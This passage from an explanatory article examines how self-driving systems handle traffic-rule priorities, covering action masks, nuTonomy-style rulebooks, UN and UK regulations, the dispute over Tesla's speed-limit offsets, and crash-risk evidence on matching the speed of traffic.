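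| Hold | allows | blocks | allows |
| Faster | allows | blocks | allows |
| Lane left | allows | allows | blocks |
| Lane right | allows | allows | blocks |

Each mask allows at least three of the five actions, but together the three masks block all five. If masking sets all five logits to the same number, softmax gives each action a 20 per cent probability, and the car picks a forbidden action at random. A DQN that gives every blocked action the same very low value will commonly take the first action on the list. In highway-env that is "lane left", which would steer the car into the one alongside.

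A priority order prevents this. The program applies the masks from most to least important and skips any mask that would leave no action. Here the distance mask leaves "slower" and the two lane changes, and the lane mask then leaves only "slower". The speed mask would remove "slower" too, so the program skips that mask and the car brakes.

The same procedure can handle the van approaching from behind. If the distance mask also covers vehicles behind the car, it leaves "faster" and the lane changes. The lane mask then removes the lane changes, so only "faster" remains and the program skips the speed limit. A designer who wants the speed limit to be absolute can mark the speed-limit mask as one the program may never skip.

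Sometimes the most important mask alone removes every action, for example when the vehicle ahead hits a wall and stops instantly. The program then needs a fallback action that no mask can remove. The merging car in *Interaction-aware Decision Making* has a hard-brake action of 4 m/s², twice its normal limit. It also has a release-brake action, available only immediately after hard braking, that returns the acceleration to zero at once instead of over the four seconds that the car's ordinary small steps would take.

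Hard braking is a good fallback when there is an obstacle ahead but a bad one when a van is close behind. Because no single fallback suits every emergency, a designer may prefer a system that compares the possible outcomes and chooses the least bad.

### Ranking the rules

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a general way to do this, developed at the self-driving company nuTonomy. Each rule is a function r that gives every possible outcome x a violation score r(x), which is zero if the outcome complies fully and rises with the seriousness of the violation. An outcome covers the paths of all the vehicles, not just the car's next action.

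A rulebook is a finite set of such rules with a ranking. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule r on which x does worse, some higher-ranked rule r′ favours x:

r(x) > r(y) implies that r′(x) < r′(y) for some r′ ranked above r

If every rule has its own place in the ranking, this works like alphabetical order. The program compares two outcomes on the most important rule and moves to the next rule only if they tie.

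Suppose the rulebook ranks avoiding collisions first, the speed limit second and progress third. The car may exceed the limit to escape the van, because avoiding a collision outranks the speed limit. It may not speed past the slow lorry in the earlier example, because that would help only with progress. Under this ranking, saving time never justifies speeding, whereas saving enough time can outweigh a penalty for speeding.

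Censi and colleagues use a 45 km/h speed limit to show why it matters how violations are scored. A rule that gives every violation a score of 1 provides no reason to slow down once the car has broken the limit. They suggest scoring the time spent above the limit, or multiplying that time by the largest excess. These two measures can rank the same escapes differently. Suppose one escape spends four seconds above the limit and peaks at 50 km/h, while another spends two seconds above it and peaks at 60 km/h. The second is better on time alone, but the first is better on the combined measure, with a score of 20 against 30.

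No outcome counts as infeasible in a rulebook. Even if every outcome is bad, the program can still choose the least bad one. This avoids the problem of the empty mask, where every action is blocked.

The ranking may leave some pairs of rules unordered. In one example, an obstacle partly blocks the car's lane. One path stays in the lane but passes close to the obstacle, and two others cross the lane boundary to leave more room. If lane-keeping and clearance are unordered, the program doesn't rank the first path against the other two. It selects the path that stays in the lane if lane-keeping ranks higher, and the shorter of the other two if clearance does.

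A developer can therefore start with an international rulebook and refine it for each country. Censi and colleagues prove that the refinements they allow keep every strict preference already in the rulebook. A new rule has to go at the bottom, because inserting it higher up could reverse earlier preferences. A regional speed rule added that way would rank below progress, so a designer who wants it to rank higher should include the speed limit in the original ranking and let each region set the number.

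Later work orders the rules in different ways. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) sorts all the rules into ranked classes, so for any two rules, either one outranks the other or they have equal priority. *ScenicRules* (2026), a driving benchmark, allows the ranking to change with the situation. An ambulance on duty may put progress above the rules on using the road correctly, and a car with weakened brakes must keep a greater distance.

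Strict ranking has a weakness if the top rule measures risk instead of actual collisions. If driving 5 m/s over the limit cut the estimated chance of a crash by one in a billion, the rulebook would require the car to speed, however unreliable the estimate. A designer can avoid this by treating all risks below some threshold as equal, but choosing the threshold requires the kind of trade-off that the ranking was meant to settle.

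The ranking can also affect who gets hurt. In another example from the paper, a car can either hit an object in its own lane or swerve into an oncoming vehicle. The rulebook gives avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault priority over avoiding those that would not, so the car hits the object. Censi and colleagues say this captures the idea behind responsibility-sensitive safety, a model that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye published in 2017. Ideally, Censi and colleagues would have national regulators set such priorities after public debate.

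nuTonomy's cars used a rulebook with a planner that searches for the path that best respects it, although the published examples are simplified. A learned policy could propose the paths instead and leave the ranking to the rulebook. That arrangement would resemble a shield that, when no lawful action remains, picks the least serious violation.

### What the regulations require

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) requires an active automated driving system to comply with the traffic rules of the country it is in, and that clause has no exception for keeping up with faster traffic. The regulation covers systems that keep a car in its lane, and in some cases change lanes, at up to 130 km/h on roads without pedestrians or cyclists.

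The clause before it requires the system to avoid any collision it can safely avoid without causing another. Neither clause refers to the other, so they do not settle whether a car may speed to escape a van. A designer using a rulebook would have to decide whether it may.

The regulation also requires the system to work out a maximum operational speed, separate from the legal limit, based on what its sensors can do in the current conditions. In fog, this speed could be well below the legal limit.

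UN Regulation 171 covers driver assistance, where a human remains responsible. Its introduction, as published by EUR-Lex, distinguishes three strengths of requirement. "The system shall" is for plain requirements, "shall aim to" is for those that circumstances may sometimes prevent the system from meeting, and "shall be designed to" is for those that inspectors check by examining the design. The introduction uses the third form for compliance with national traffic rules during manoeuvres that the system starts itself. A designer could meet this requirement with a mask or a rulebook that an inspector can read, but it is harder to see how an inspector would check a rule that exists only in a network's weights.

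In June 2026, a UN forum adopted a broader regulation for automated driving, which GlobalAutoRegs lists as number 185. According to UN News (2026), the car must drive at least as well as a competent human, and manufacturers must show that it obeys traffic rules through tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads. A competent driver may not be a typical one, so speeding does not meet the standard merely because most people do it.

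Under the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle counts as driving itself legally if the risk that it will commit a traffic offence is acceptably low. Training a policy with a penalty can make violations rare but not impossible, so such a policy fits this test better than it fits an unqualified duty to comply.

### Tesla's adjustable limits

Tesla has argued publicly for letting a car exceed the speed limit. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system steers, accelerates and brakes while a human driver watches. According to Claims Journal (2026), the system can exceed the limit in the United States, where drivers choose from profiles that include Sloth, Chill, Standard, Hurry and Mad Max.

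In Europe, Tesla offered Speed Offset, which let the driver set the car's maximum speed a chosen percentage above the detected limit. It also offered Contextual Max Speed, which adjusts the maximum to the surroundings, including the speed of other traffic.

Finland's transport agency, Traficom (2026), summarised two reasons for the offset in its assessment of the system. The car may have detected a limit that is too low, and a car that keeps strictly to the limit could disrupt traffic when other drivers don't. But the offset also makes deliberate speeding possible, and Traficom noted that speeding is already very common in Finland. It allowed up to 50 per cent above the detected limit, but the car could not exceed the 120 km/h maximum on motorways.

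The European Transport Safety Council asked regulators to reject the offset altogether. According to Auto.cz's *Tesla FSD znovu naráží na rychlostní limity*, the council cites a paragraph in UN Regulation 171 that bars systems from letting the driver set a default margin above the speed limit. The council also says Tesla's exemption from the European rules did not cover the offset.

Germany then agreed a lower margin with Tesla. In November 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved this and a new name, Tesla Assisted Driving. According to Tesla Mag's *De +50 % à +10 %* (2026), the margin fell from 50 to 10 per cent and now resets to zero each time the car starts.

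| Detected limit | Maximum with 50% margin | Maximum with 10% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 45 km/h | 33 km/h |
| 50 km/h | 75 km/h | 55 km/h |
| 100 km/h | 150 km/h | 110 km/h |

Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car using the whole of a 50 per cent margin over the limit needs 2.25 times the braking distance it needs at the limit, compared with 1.21 times for a 10 per cent margin. The reset also makes the detected limit the default, so the driver has to choose to speed on each trip. UA.News' *Tesla limits speeding for driver-assistance system in Europe* adds that other speed-related functions are now off by default, but that RDW did not specify which. The approval applies in ten European countries, and a vote on the rest of the European Union could come in December at the earliest.

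### Whether other drivers reveal the limit

Contextual Max Speed is based on a different argument, that the speed of traffic is evidence about the limit. Tesla says in *Article 39*, the safety case it published for European regulators, that the function corrects wrongly detected limits. The European Transport Safety Council replies that speeding cars are not a reliable guide to the legal limit.

The disagreement depends on how often the detected limit is wrong compared with how often traffic speeds. Suppose a car detects a limit of 20 m/s while everyone around it drives at 30. Assume that the detected limit is too low 5 per cent of the time, and that traffic then always drives at 30. If traffic also drives at 30 in 10 per cent of the places where the limit really is 20, the detected limit is wrong in only about a third of the cases where traffic drives at 30, and matching the traffic would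 usually mean speeding. If the 10 per cent is instead 1 per cent, the detected limit is wrong in about 84 per cent of those cases.

Tesla supports the function with 708 samples of European driving in which the car exceeded the detected limit near at least one other vehicle. Removing cases below 25 km/h left 680. The car was faster than the median speed of the surrounding traffic in only 12 of these, and it was not faster than the fastest vehicle nearby in any of the 12.

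This is good evidence that the car did not lead the speeding. It is weaker evidence that speeding was appropriate, because the samples do not separate cases where the limit was misread from cases where it was correct but everyone was breaking it. A car following another cannot drive faster than it for long anyway.

A wrongly detected or wrongly applied limit is the more likely cause of the speeding that Johanna.be found in 30 km/h zones in Belgium. According to the European Transport Safety Council, neither Contextual Max Speed nor Speed Offset was in use in that test.

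Tesla's driving policy is a neural network trained to imitate good human driving rather than trained purely by reward. Its maximum speed resembles a clamp that the driver or the traffic can change. An outside observer cannot tell from the car's behaviour whether the software clamps the network's speed at the maximum or gives the network the maximum as an input. This matters for safety because the network could exceed a maximum given as an input, but not one enforced by a clamp.

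### When nobody is driving

European regulators have justified the margin by pointing to the driver's responsibility. Claims Journal quotes an Estonian official who said the country approved the system, despite concerns about speeding, because the driver remains ultimately responsible. That reasoning does not apply to a robotaxi, which has no driver to choose a profile or pay a fine.

The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, is considering a petition about Tesla robotaxis that allegedly sped in active school zones. Infobae's *Estados Unidos investiga si los robotaxis de Tesla superan el límite* (2026) reports that the petition covers about 1,000 vehicles and is based on three videos and four incidents in NHTSA's own database, with no reported crashes or injuries. NHTSA has not yet opened a formal investigation. UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools*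 gives about 21 January 2027 as the deadline for deciding whether to open one.

NHTSA had already opened a separate investigation in October 2025 into traffic violations by Tesla's supervised system, including running red lights and driving in the wrong lane. Days later, according to Infobae, Tesla released the Mad Max profile.

Tesla's supervised system failed three of the 652 school-zone tests in the company's European safety case. A test counted as a failure if the safety driver had to intervene, so the results do not show how a robotaxi in Texas behaves without a safety driver. School zones are also hard for any method in this field, because the limit can depend on the time of day and on whether the school is open.

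Waymo, which also runs driverless taxis, offers a precedent for treating traffic violations as a software defect. It voluntarily recalled its software in December 2025, after the Austin school district reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses about 20 times.

### Whether obeying the limit in faster traffic is dangerous

The argument for matching traffic depends on the premise that a slower car causes crashes. If a car keeps to 25 m/s in a lane where the other vehicles drive at 30 m/s and are 60 metres apart, a new vehicle catches up with it every 12 seconds and has to brake or change lane. No vehicle would catch up with it if it also drove at 30 m/s.

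Speeding makes other crashes worse. If two cars brake at 6 m/s² for the same obstacle, the one that started at 25 m/s stops after 52 metres. At that point, the one that started at 30 m/s is still moving at almost 17 m/s, or 60 km/h.

The best-known evidence for matching the speed of traffic is David Solomon's *Accidents on Main Rural Highways Related to Speed, Driver, and Vehicle* (1964). Solomon found that American drivers going much slower or much faster than average had more crashes than those near the average speed. But some of the slow vehicles were slowing down to turn, which is risky for reasons that have little to do with cruising speed.

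In *Travelling Speed and the Risk of Crash Involvement* (1997), Craig Kloeden and colleagues reported a different pattern in Adelaide. On roads with a 60 km/h limit, the risk of a crash that caused injury roughly doubled with every 5 km/h above 60. They found no significant increase in risk for drivers travelling below 60 km/h.

City streets in Adelaide differ from an American highway, so neither study is enough to settle what a self-driving car should do on a motorway. Tesla's collision data is not enough either. The company reports 40 to 69 per cent fewer major collisions with its system than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features, depending on the type of road. But Tesla compares the whole system with human drivers, not the same system with and without permission to speed, and does not control for traffic density or weather.

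A designer can reduce the danger of driving slower than surrounding traffic while keeping the car within the limit. Highway-env gives a small reward for keeping right, where faster drivers expect slower cars, and a larger reward would make the car more likely to stay there when traffic is speeding. On a road with one lane in each direction, the car has no slower lane to move into, and drivers stuck behind it may overtake where they shouldn't.
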